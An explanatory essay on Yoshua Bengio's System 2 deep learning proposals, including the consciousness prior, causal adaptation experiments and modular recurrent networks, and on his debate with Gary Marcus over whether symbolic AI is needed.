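# Yoshua Bengio's System 2 deep learning program, his reply to Gary Marcus and his turn to AI risk

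## What Bengio said deep learning lacked in 2019

Yoshua Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. According to his website, he is the most cited computer scientist in the world.

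Deep learning is a way of training artificial neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. A photograph, for example, enters as a long list of numbers. Each layer of units turns the list from the layer below into a new one, and the last layer gives an answer, such as "dog". During training, a procedure measures the error in the answer, calculates how a small change in each connection would affect that error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. After a great many such steps, the middle layers hold useful features of the input that no engineer specified. By 2019, deep learning had produced good speech and image recognition, much better machine translation, and a program that beat the best human players at Go.

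Bengio borrowed a distinction from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking that people find hard to put into words. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking that people can usually explain. A driver on the way home relies on System 1 and can chat with a passenger, but in a strange city the same driver needs System 2, reads every sign and asks the passenger to be quiet. Bengio thought deep learning did System 1 tasks well and had barely begun on System 2.

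He also criticized the assumption, behind most machine-learning theory, that the examples a system meets in use come from the same probability distribution as its training examples (usually abbreviated iid, for "independent and identically distributed"). Without some link between old data and new, there would be no reason to expect a rule that fits one to fit the other. But a vision system trained on summer roads will encounter snow. Researchers commonly shuffle their data before dividing it into a training set and a test set, so the assumption holds in their experiments even though it fails in the real world.

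### The faults, and whether size would cure them

Bengio brought these ideas together in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, an invited lecture at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in Vancouver on December 11, 2019. On his first slide, he credited the field with "amazing progress in this century" and then listed what still separated it from human-level AI.

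The first fault on Bengio's slide was poor sample efficiency, meaning that networks needed far more examples than a person does to learn a new task. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), a report on the lecture, gives the example of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which needed 45,000 years' worth of play before it beat the world champions. The next fault was dependence on human labels. Someone who tags photographs as "cat" or "dog" has already decided that those categories matter, and the network only learns to apply them. The last was "stupid errors". Networks could fail badly when conditions shifted a little, or when someone made small changes to an image to fool them.

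On the same slide, Bengio asked whether bigger models, more data and faster computers would be enough ("Just get a bigger brain?") and answered no. He had already told an audience in Montreal that October that "many pieces in the puzzle" were missing, according to Synced's *Yoshua Bengio on Human vs Machine Intelligence* (2019). He was blunter in *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning* (2019), a remote lecture to Peking University on October 8, where he put "understanding" in quotation marks and called trained systems' understanding "very shallow and superficial". He said these systems "cheat" by relying on surface regularities in the data, so they break when those regularities change.

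Bengio still held this view in July 2021. *Deep Learning for AI*, which he wrote with LeCun and Hinton, granted that scaling up often improves performance dramatically. It cited the language model GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable parameters and wrote noticeably better text than its predecessor with 1.5 billion. But it maintained that scale alone could not overcome the method's "fundamental deficiencies". The systems of the day did have these faults, but the argument is weaker as a forecast about larger systems, because Bengio offered no measurement of how the faults change as models grow.

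### Three missing pieces

The NeurIPS slides list three things deep learning would need: out-of-distribution generalization, higher-level cognition, and the perspective of an agent. Bengio insisted that they were connected, so progress on one would help with the others.

Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on data from different conditions than the training data. Bengio was most interested in systematic generalization, a term from linguistics for understanding new combinations of known concepts. A new combination may have zero probability under the training distribution, in which case more data from the same source would never include it. One of his examples is a science fiction story, which readers follow easily although nobody has lived through anything like it. Another is a person who escapes from a car by smashing the window with a headrest. Ordinary driving never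 pairs headrests with broken glass, but someone who knows that a headrest comes off, that it is hard, and that glass shatters can combine these facts on the spot.

According to the slide, networks in 2019 were "not very successful" at this. Three days later, Bengio presented some evidence in a workshop talk at the same conference, *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019). It came from CLOSURE, a set of seven tests he had built with Dzmitry Bahdanau, Aaron Courville and others. The tested networks had learned to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. Some training questions picked out an object by comparison with another ("the same size as the brown cube"), and others asked whether two objects matched in color. CLOSURE combined the two forms in one question, a change a person would hardly notice. Two leading networks that learned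 the whole task from examples struggled on six of the seven tests.

Bengio's higher-level cognition included reasoning, planning and the concepts they operate on. Deep networks could already combine features to some extent, since each layer builds its features from those below. Bengio also wanted the free recombination found in language and abstract thought, but his slide has only "TBD" beside that item. He wanted networks to learn causes too. He observed that the concepts people name with words tend to be causes or effects of one another, whereas no pixel in a photograph causes another pixel. He intended neural networks to acquire all this themselves, without a return to symbolic AI, which reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols.

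The agent's perspective matters because an agent, a system that selects actions to achieve goals, can never count on stable data. The data distribution changes when the agent moves to a new place, its goals change, or other agents act. Bengio also argued in the Peking lecture that an agent has to act, rather than just watch, to discover some features of the world, such as which things it can move independently of everything else.

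### The consciousness prior

Most of this is a list of what Bengio wanted. The part of the lecture with a definite mathematical form came from *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017), which set out a design for System 2 processing. Bengio revised the paper on December 1, 2019, ten days before the keynote. A prior is an assumption that a learner makes about the world before it sees any data. It is a form of inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

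The design has two levels. At each moment t, a network called the encoder combines an observation xₜ with what came before to produce a very large collection of elements hₜ, which Bengio calls the unconscious state. This state contains everything that could come to mind at that moment. For a person holding a ball, it might include the ball, the hand, the color of the wall and the noise of traffic.

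Attention then selects from the collection. It is a learned mechanism that scores each element of hₜ by how well it matches the current context, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a blend in which the high-scoring elements dominate. Because the weights vary smoothly, ordinary training can adjust them, and the network learns where to attend. The few elements that get through form the conscious state cₜ, a "thought". In the paper's notation

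cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁, zₜ),

so the new thought depends on the unconscious state, the previous thought, the contents of memory m, and some random noise z. The noise lets the system try out different interpretations or plans instead of always producing the same one. The new thought may then enter memory, and it influences what the system perceives and does next.

Each selected element has a name as well as a value. The next stage of computation can do little with "one meter" unless it is tagged "height of the ball". The tag also allows learning from mistakes, because the system can store a prediction about the ball's height, find the later observation under the same name, and compare them.

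So far this is a description of machinery. Bengio calls it a prior because he thinks the machinery would pay off only in a world with a particular structure. If a thought holds just a few elements and is still useful, then a few variables must often be enough to predict another. He expressed this with a factor graph, a way of writing the joint probability of many variables as a product of smaller pieces:

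P(V) ∝ ∏ₖ fₖ(Vₛₖ)

V is the set of all the high-level variables, and P(V) is the probability of one complete assignment of values to them. Each factor fₖ takes only the subset of variables Vₛₖ and returns a high number when their values fit together and a low number when they do not. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Any joint distribution has a factor graph, even if it is only a single factor that covers every variable, so the substantive claim is that the graph is sparse, with only a few variables in each factor.

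Bengio's example is the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". Its two yes-or-no variables are D, whether the person drops the ball, and G, whether the ball is on the ground a moment later. With invented numbers, the factor might be 99 for "dropped, on the ground" and 1 for "dropped, not on the ground". The sentence does not apply when nobody drops the ball, so the factor is 50 for each of the other two combinations. If no other factor involves G, everything else in the product cancels, including anything about the wall or the traffic, and the probability that a dropped ball ends up on the ground is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%.

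A full table for twenty yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ entries, just over a million, while thirty factors of three variables each need 30 × 8 = 240 in total. Bengio adds that most factors should be strong, as this one is. A 50-50 factor would not be worth storing, just as a sentence that rules nothing out is not worth saying.

Bengio's sparsity assumption was that high-level variables are related, but that each relation involves only a few of them. Some researchers at the time were trying to learn high-level variables that were statistically independent. Bengio thought they had misread the goal, since balls and hands, or knives and forks, plainly go together. The sparsity assumption does not hold for raw images. In the spoken keynote, transcribed by machine in Coconote's *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, he noted that one cannot easily find five pixels such that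 four of them predict the fifth with high accuracy. He saw this as an advantage, because a system trained to make strong predictions from few variables would have to find variables better suited to this than pixels, and those should resemble the concepts that people have words for.

The case for all this rests mainly on an analogy with language, where sentences are short and often true. But short sentences work partly because the listener supplies the rest. Someone told that a dropped ball will fall to the ground assumes that there is no table in the way and no string attached. Bengio would presumably reply that the graph is only, in the paper's words, "a very rough approximation of the world" for planning and reasoning. He himself raised a harder problem, which is how to train the attention. A system rewarded for predicting one element from another will pick pairs that are easy to predict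 but useless to know. He left the right objective as an open question, and the paper has no experiments, though he advised starting with toy ones.

### What kind of consciousness this is

Bengio took the bottleneck from cognitive science. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed, many specialized processes run in the brain at once, outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all the other processes. Bengio kept the idea that only a little information is selected at a time and then broadcast widely. He added that such a bottleneck might be useful because it suits a world with sparse dependencies. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Anirudh Goyal and Bengio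 suggested that evolution may have forced human knowledge into sparse form by keeping working memory small.

Bengio's proposals do not explain what it is like to be conscious. He counts as conscious whatever people can report in language, and in the 2017 paper he set aside both the self and subjective perception. A member of the NeurIPS audience asked whether machines of this kind might have experiences that would give them moral standing. Bengio replied that he had "only talked about the easy problem of consciousness", the philosophers' term for explaining what consciousness does rather than why there is any experience at all. Another questioner asked how he reconciled a sparse graph with integrated information theory, a rival account that ties consciousness to how much information the parts of a system share. He said that he didn't, and that he found the theory rather mystical.

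### The localized change hypothesis

A sparse graph describes how the world is at one time. Bengio still needed to replace the iid assumption with another assumption about how new data relate to old, because a learner that expects arbitrary change can conclude nothing from experience. He proposed that most changes in data come from an intervention, a change that someone or something imposes on one or a few causes, while the other mechanisms stay the same. The motivation is physical, since an action happens at a particular place and time. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues had suggested in 2012 that the mechanisms of a causal system are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. Bengio added that only a few of them change at once.

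Bengio uses sunglasses as an example. Putting them on changes the light on every part of the retina, so for a system that works with pixels, everything changes. In a model with the right variables, only one changes, from "no sunglasses" to "sunglasses". Such a small change takes little information to specify, so the model needs few observations to detect it and adapt.

This works only if the model divides its knowledge in the right places. Suppose that rain always wets a street and that a cleaning truck wets it on one dry day in ten. One model stores how often it rains and, separately, how rain and trucks wet the street. If the model is moved from a city where it rains on 50% of days to one where it rains on 10%, only the first number needs to change. A second model stores how often the street is wet and how often a wet street means rain. It describes the first city equally well, but both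 of its numbers are wrong in the new one: the street is wet on 19% of days instead of 55%, and a wet street means rain 53% of the time instead of 91%. Bengio argued in Peking that standard neural networks have the second model's problem or a worse one, since every parameter takes part in every relationship. Adapting to one change therefore disturbs everything else the network has learned.

Shuffling data therefore discards useful information. If changes reveal where one mechanism ends and another begins, a learner should see them in the order they happen. Bengio quoted his colleague Léon Bottou on this point: "Nature does not shuffle environments, we shouldn't." But a change is small only when described in the right variables, which a camera does not provide. An encoder has to find them first, and in the Peking slides Bengio called it "the mythical encoder".

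## The dispute with Gary Marcus over what deep learning is

Bengio was betting that neural networks could learn suitable variables, and ways of combining them, from data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology at New York University, doubted it. He agreed with Bengio about much of what deep learning lacked, and had been pointing out similar gaps in neural networks since the 1990s, but he thought any solution would have to include symbolic AI.

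### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018). He wrote that deep learning needs too much data and that what it learns transfers poorly to slightly different tasks. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a clause, and it struggles with inferences that go beyond the text in front of it. Its workings are opaque, it makes little use of what people already know, and it does not separate causes from correlations. It assumes a stable world, its answers cannot be fully trusted, and engineers find it hard to build on. Several of these complaints came up again in Bengio's keynote almost two years later.

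Marcus's evidence included a recent study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested sixteen systems that answer questions about a passage. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback in a Super Bowl, but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence about a Jeff Dean in the invented "Champ Bowl".

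The central experiment in his argument dated from 1997, when Marcus trained small networks to copy a number, so that 12 should produce 12. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network would answer 14, or 1110. Adding units or layers did not help.

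The training procedure explains why. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit learned to give 0 every time. The last input unit was also always 0. Training changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the connections from that unit never changed. A person who sees 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 as 1010 assumes that the last digit works like the others, but nothing in these networks favored that assumption.

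Even numbers alone fit two rules, "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, and write 0 there". The experiment therefore measures the inductive bias of one kind of network, and other kinds have different biases. A network that reuses the same connections for every digit would get the odd numbers right. Marcus granted that one such technique, convolution, which lets a network recognize an object wherever it appears in an image, solves one class of these problems. He added that nobody had found a general solution within deep learning, which was true in 2018.

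Marcus's preferred remedy was symbol manipulation. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he divided it into variables, instances, bindings and operations. In the equation y = x + 2, x is a variable, 3 is an instance, setting x to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. The equation works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. Nearly all software works this way, and Marcus thought that people do too. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta". After a couple of minutes, the infants could recognize the same pattern in new syllables.

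Marcus admitted that this machinery explains nothing about learning, which is why he wanted hybrid systems. He cited AlphaGo, which combines neural networks that judge Go positions with a symbolic search through a tree of possible moves, and plays better than the networks alone. His 2020 paper also called for large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, for reasoning, and for internal models that keep track of things in the world. To show why such models were needed, he gave the language model GPT-2 a story about six frogs on a log, in which two leave and three join. GPT-2's continuation put the number of frogs at seventeen. The example was better evidence about GPT-2 than about the method, because later language models do such sums easily without a built-in mechanism for counting.

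### The interview that started the quarrel

In November 2018, Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning, causality and exploration of the world. Marcus wrote in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for Nautilus, that he had "agreed with virtually every word" and had posted the interview on Twitter, expecting a few retweets. He thought Bengio "was pretty much saying the same thing" as he himself had in 2012, when he called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines".

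LeCun reacted angrily. By Marcus's account, LeCun accused him of hating deep learning and told him that someone who did not develop algorithms had no right to criticize it. Marcus rejected both charges. In a post of November 26, which The Next Web reproduced, LeCun also wrote that everyone could see that something was missing and that "the interesting question is precisely what." He expected deep learning to be part of the solution, and he defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions". The gradient measures how each connection affects the network's error, and ordinary training uses it to adjust the network. LeCun's definition covers many possible designs, but it excludes any part that training cannot adjust in this way.

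### What Bengio wanted to keep from symbolic AI

Bengio's answer, on one slide of the 2019 keynote, was that he wanted much of what symbolic AI offers, namely systematic generalization, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and the ability to manipulate "variables, instances, references & indirection". Indirection means referring to a value by name instead of handling it directly. Bengio's list is very similar to Marcus's own, and the two men differed mainly on how to build a system with these properties.

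Bengio listed five requirements that he thought rule-based systems failed to meet. A system must learn efficiently on a large scale, whereas engineers had written the rules of classical AI by hand. Its concepts must be grounded in perception, so that "ball" is connected to how balls look and move. It also needs distributed representations, which encode a concept as a pattern across many numbers. The patterns for "cat" and "dog" can overlap, so something learned about one carries over to the other, whereas two bare symbols have no overlap that would allow this.

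The remaining requirements concern reasoning. A program that searches for a proof or a plan has far more possible steps than it can check. Bengio wanted a trained network to guess which ones are worth trying, as an experienced chess player considers only a few moves. He also wanted the system to handle uncertainty, since most everyday knowledge has exceptions.

TechTalks reported that when an audience member described all this as a hybrid approach, Bengio replied that he was not proposing to combine symbolic AI with neural networks. Earlier in the talk he had used the word "rule" and quickly explained that he did not mean it in the symbolic sense. In 2018 he had given the writer Martin Ford one reason for his position: "your brain is all neural networks". The brain is good evidence that some neural network can reason, but it does not show how, and Marcus had argued since 2001 that neurons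 could themselves implement variables and bindings.

The slide is also a little unfair to symbolic AI. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, who had spent two decades combining logic with neural networks, complained in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) that Hinton used "symbolic AI" to mean expert systems that couldn't learn. Researchers had built symbolic systems that learn rules from examples, and others that combine logic with probability. Bengio's objections about learning and uncertainty apply much better to the classical systems of the 1980s than to these. His objections about perception and distributed representations are harder to answer, and even Marcus wanted neural networks for perception.

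### The Montreal debate

Bengio and Marcus debated at Mila on the evening of December 23, 2019, twelve days after the keynote. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI moderated. Marcus argued that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic", while Bengio held that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework". Both quotations appear in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022).

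Accounts of the debate differ on how far apart the two men were. AIhub (2020) reported that they agreed on hybrid systems but disagreed about terminology and the history of the methods. Marcus wrote two months later that a "long-overdue thaw" seemed to be coming, because Bengio had talked about passing variables by name, a standard technique in symbolic programming. In 2022, Marcus recalled that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" at the debate. These accounts are compatible if Bengio accepted the functions of symbols but rejected a separate symbolic component. AIhub also defined a hybrid loosely, as deep learning "used in tandem with other AI methods", so people with different plans could agree on it.

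The argument continued in writing over Christmas, and Montreal.AI's page on the debate lists the exchange. On December 26, Marcus published a "post mortem" subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio replied the same day. Marcus answered on December 27 with *A research program is not a set of techniques*. Bengio then posted a definition of deep learning, and Marcus ended the exchange on January 1 with a post on science, engineering and terminology.

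Bengio defined deep learning broadly, as an approach, inspired by the brain's neural networks, to building machines that discover useful internal representations by composing learned features and functions. Marcus gave a less generous version of this definition the following March, in a discussion that MIT Technology Review published as *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020). He said Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as "that it be neurologically based".

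The distinction in Marcus's title matters because a technique can fail a test. For example, anyone can train a particular network on even numbers and see what it does with 15. If the network fails, supporters of the research program can adopt a new technique and still call it deep learning. If "deep learning" means whatever deep-learning researchers do next, the claim that deep learning will one day reason is nearly impossible to refute.

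### Whose definition moved?

Marcus's definition was more dated than Bengio's. In 2018, Marcus wrote that deep learning, "as it is primarily used," was a statistical technique for classifying patterns, and put its other applications in a footnote. By the end of 2019, Bengio was presenting networks that used attention to operate on sets of objects, each with a name and a value. The three-layer networks of 1997 were a poor guide to what these newer networks could do.

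But the failures that Marcus described were still current. Jia and Liang's results were from 2017, and the CLOSURE tests, which Bengio helped design, exposed the same kind of weakness in networks from 2019. Bengio never disputed that this weakness existed.

Marcus also had reason to think Bengio had changed his position. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called in Nature for new paradigms that would replace rules applied to symbols with "operations on large vectors" (lists of numbers). Readers of that article would hardly have expected Bengio to ask for variables and references four years later. But he had not strictly contradicted it, because he still wanted the computation to be done with vectors. His ambitions for deep learning had grown, and he needed a definition of it broad enough to include them.

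The keynote slide is therefore a better guide to Bengio's commitments than his definition. The slide would have been wrong if a system with hand-written rules and an untrained search procedure had turned out to reason best, whatever anyone called it.

Marcus also used his term, "hybrid", broadly. He counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it searches a tree of moves, although trained networks guide that search in the way Bengio had asked for. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb went further and classified a factor-graph proposal by Bengio and colleagues as neurosymbolic integration, a label Bengio refused.

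D'Avila Garcez and Lamb suggested a more useful distinction, between systems in which a neural component and a symbolic one exchange results and systems whose designers translate the logic into the network or its training. In a system of the first kind, a network might recognize the objects in a picture and a logic program might reason about them. Logic tensor networks are an example of the second kind. They turn a statement such as "all cats are animals" into a score between 0 and 1 that measures how well the network's answers satisfy it, and training raises the score along with accuracy.

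A separate symbolic component gives exact answers and works for inputs of any size. But it needs clean symbols as input, and it usually blocks the gradient, so the perceptual network cannot learn from the component's mistakes. A fully neural system can learn from all its errors, which mattered most to Bengio, but it lacks the guarantee Marcus cared about most, that it will follow the rule on unfamiliar cases.

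### Are learned symbols still symbols?

The dispute over the word "hybrid" returned in 2022, when LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning published an essay in the magazine Noema. They wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that symbolic manipulation was necessary for human-like AI, and that the remaining dispute was whether it had to be there from the start or a network could learn it. They reserved "hybrid" for models with a "non-differentiable symbolic manipulator", a component that gradients cannot pass through.

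Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022) that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He argued that whether a system manipulates symbols now is a separate question from how it developed that ability. He is right, but his answer makes the hybrid thesis much easier to satisfy. If a network with no symbolic parts learned to handle variables reliably, both Marcus and LeCun could claim to have been right, Marcus by calling it a hybrid and LeCun by calling it deep learning.

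A real disagreement remained over what engineers should build in. Marcus thought some symbolic machinery was probably innate in people, and that building in a little of it would make learning more efficient, as convolution had for images. His experiment with infants only partly supports the claim of innateness, because they had already had seven months to learn, although later work found similar abilities in newborns. He also granted that networks might in principle learn symbol manipulation, but said the networks of 2022 had not done so reliably. His example was Minerva, a mathematical language model from Google that had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. LeCun and Browning had warned against mistaking "hurdles for walls", and they were right about mathematics, where reasoning models have since far surpassed Minerva.

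### Lake and Baroni's experiment

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had supplied some of the best evidence for Marcus's side. In 2017, they tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on new combinations of familiar commands. They reported that the networks "fail spectacularly" when the task requires systematic recombination. In October 2023, they published a very different result in Nature, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*.

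They began by teaching 25 people a tiny invented language, in which some words stand for colored circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. After studying 14 examples, the participants gave the correct answer about 80% of the time, including for phrases longer than any in the examples.

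Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a long series of such languages. Each language gave the words new meanings, so remembering "dax" from the last one did not help. The network had to work out the meaning of each new phrase from a few examples, and only the skill of combining parts was useful across languages. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn, which Bengio had also recommended in his keynote. The network did about as well as the people on languages it had never encountered.

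This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need built-in rules to generalize systematically, because the transformer had none, and it favors Bengio's side on what to build in. Marcus still has a reply, since Lake and Baroni used explicit grammars to produce the training languages, and the network learned only the kinds of generalization it had practiced. On other tests, it failed when the correct output was longer than any in training or when a sentence had an unfamiliar structure, while a symbolic program with the right rules would have handled both.

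### A definition they could share

Bengio and Marcus agreed more often after 2022, and both signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025) with 31 others, including first author Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency".

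Hendrycks and colleagues made this measurable by taking ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and weighting each at 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The score for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the ability closest to Bengio's System 2, rose from 0 to 7 out of 10. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

An author list this long is weak evidence of what any one author thinks. But the definition fits both men's views, because it depends only on what a system can do. A neural network and a hybrid would take the same tests, and how they were built wouldn't affect their scores.

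## How the program was tested and how machine reasoning arrived

Bengio's localized change hypothesis holds that most changes in data come from an intervention on one or a few causes. If so, a model that divides its knowledge along causal lines should need little new data to adapt, which researchers can test. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) used the speed of adaptation to infer what causes what.

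### Finding the cause by speed

Suppose a variable A causes a variable B, and each has ten possible values. One model stores P(A), the probability of each value of A, and P(B|A), the probability of each value of B given each value of A. The reversed model stores P(B) and P(A|B). Either model can represent any joint distribution of A and B, so in general data from a single unchanging source cannot show which model has the causal direction right.

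Suppose that P(A) changes while the way A produces B stays the same. For example, it might rain more often while people open their umbrellas in the rain as before. The ten probabilities in P(A) must add up to one, so nine numbers determine them, and the correct model has to relearn only those nine. Its other 90 numbers, nine for each value of A, are still right. In the reversed model, the change generally alters both P(B) and P(A|B), a total of 9 + 90 = 99 numbers. Bengio and colleagues also proved that if part of a model is already right and its mechanism hasn't changed, the expected gradient there is zero, so new examples don't push it in any particular direction.

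They ran 10,000 simulations, pairing each of 100 starting distributions with 100 changed ones. The correct model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest over the first 10 to 20 examples and disappeared once the reversed model had enough data to catch up.

To learn from this race, the method keeps a number γ and converts it into a probability, σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ), which is the current belief that A causes B. After each change, both models get a short run of new examples and adjust to them one at a time. Let L₁ be the product of the probabilities that the A-causes-B model gave to the examples as they arrived, and L₂ the same product for the reversed model. The meta-transfer objective is to minimize

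R = −log[σ(γ)L₁ + (1 − σ(γ))L₂],

which is small when the model with more belief behind it has predicted well. The gradient has a simple form:

∂R/∂γ = σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L₁ − log L₂.

The second term, σ(γ + Δ), is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after this run of examples. Each update subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from γ, so the belief moves part of the way there. Suppose the belief starts at 50% and the first model gives the new data nine times the probability that the second does. Bayes' rule then gives 90%, so the gradient is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. With a step size of 1, γ rises from 0 to 0.4, and the belief rises to about 60%.

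In the experiments, the belief started at 50% and approached 100% within 500 such runs, whether each variable had ten values or a hundred. When neural networks replaced the probability tables, 50 to 100 runs were enough.

The method still had to be given the variables A and B. In a last experiment, Bengio and colleagues used a rotation to blend the two variables in each observed quantity, then trained an encoder on the same objective to undo the mixing. It found a correct angle, but it had only one adjustable number and was far simpler than the "mythical encoder" that would find concepts in camera images.

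### When the wrong model adapts faster

The main simulations changed only the cause, A. The paper acknowledged that the correct model's advantage would be smaller if the link from A to B changed instead. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the incorrect model could even have the advantage in that case.

They began by replacing the argument from counting parameters. Standard bounds on the speed of gradient training depend on how far the parameters have to move, measured as the sum of the squared distances, and not usually on how many have to change. When the cause changes and each variable has K values, this sum is at least K times as large for the reversed model, which supports the original result.

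If someone instead hands out umbrellas at random, whatever the weather, B no longer depends on A. The correct model must then learn B's new distribution K times, once for each value of A. The reversed model learns it only once, in P(B), but must also remove the old connection from P(A|B). If the new distribution is far enough from the old ones, the K copies require more change, and the reversed model adapts faster.

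This happened in simulations with 20 values per variable. The correct model's lead after changes to the cause was larger than its deficit after changes to the effect, so it still did better on an even mixture of the two. But those simulations used the 2019 paper's method of drawing distributions. With another method, the correct model led only slightly when the cause changed, and neither model led consistently when the effect changed.

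Le Priol and colleagues wrote that their counterexamples falsified the initial hypothesis that the true causal model always adapts fastest. The world may still change locally, as Bengio supposed, but a learner that doesn't know whether a change started in the cause or the effect can't safely infer the causal direction from adaptation speed alone. A later comparison, *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), found only "slightly faster adaptation" for causal models than for other structured ones.

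### Modules that compete for input

The other main experiment built the sparse connections of the consciousness prior into a network. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, including Bengio, 2019) started from recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward from one step to the next. In an ordinary recurrent network, such as an LSTM, every part of the memory can affect every other part at each step. The researchers thought this was a poor match for a world in which, for example, two balls move separately except when they collide.

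They divided the memory into modules, typically six, each with its own parameters. At each step, every module uses attention to compare the current input with a blank. Only the modules that give the least attention to the blank read the input and update their memories. These modules then use attention again to read from the memories of all the modules, including the inactive ones. A module thus resembles a function in a computer program, because it can take any object that matches its query as its argument. This was one concrete version of the variables and references that Bengio wanted from symbolic AI.

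In the copying test, a network reads ten random digits followed by a run of blanks, then has to repeat the digits. All the networks learned to do this perfectly with 50 blanks. With 200, the modular network had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a transformer and 3.56 for an LSTM with the same total memory size. The design suits this test very well because a module that ignores blanks keeps what it has stored. But a version with a single module, which had nothing to compete with, scored 0.2, so specialization can't explain all of the advantage over the LSTM.

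The networks also had to recognize handwritten digits at higher resolutions than in training. At 19 by 19 pixels, the best modular network was right 73% of the time, against 52% for both the LSTM and the transformer. At 24 by 24, it was right 38% of the time, which was better than the others but still poor.

Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a standard Atari-playing agent with six modules and kept the other settings the same. With five modules active at a time, the average score was higher in 35 of 41 games, lower in five and equal in one. It rose from about 26,000 to 230,000 in Demon Attack and fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in Kangaroo. Each average covers only three runs. The agents played the same games they had trained on, so the scores are better evidence of faster learning than of generalization to new conditions.

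None of this showed that the modules had divided the work to match the real mechanisms. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested that directly, using artificial data with known rules. In the simplest task, the network received two numbers and a label, and the label determined how to weight the numbers before adding them. There were between 2 and 32 rules and always as many modules as rules, so a perfect network could give each rule its own module.

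The researchers trained about 20,000 models and found that modular networks usually beat single networks, but often by a small margin. Networks did much better when the researchers assigned a module to each rule by hand, especially when there were many rules. When the networks had to learn the assignment, they used some modules for several rules and underused others, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting only the rule's label decide which modules were active helped a little.

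This was awkward for Bengio's program. He had rejected hand-built symbolic components partly because a network could learn the structure it needed. Here the network could represent a good structure, but ordinary training did not find it. Every training step used fresh examples, so a shortage of data was not the reason. Mittal and colleagues concluded that such networks needed still more inductive biases.

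### What Bengio expected from scale

The experiments were small, but Bengio drew a broad conclusion about what larger networks would lack. In a 2022 revision of *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio called larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". These included causal variables, sparse dependencies and reusable pieces of knowledge.

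The same paper contains the best argument against this forecast. Goyal and Bengio described inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and accepted that more data can make up for weak ones. They added that even a good bias may help less on very large datasets, so they recommended testing such biases on new tasks with few examples. Meanwhile, companies were training language models on much of the public internet, the kind of very large dataset where a built-in bias helps least.

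Bengio returned to the subject with his doctoral student Edward Hu in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, dated March 2023 on Bengio's website. They began by admitting that "scaling seems to work really well". But language models still made factual errors and behaved unpredictably, and they thought further scaling was "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

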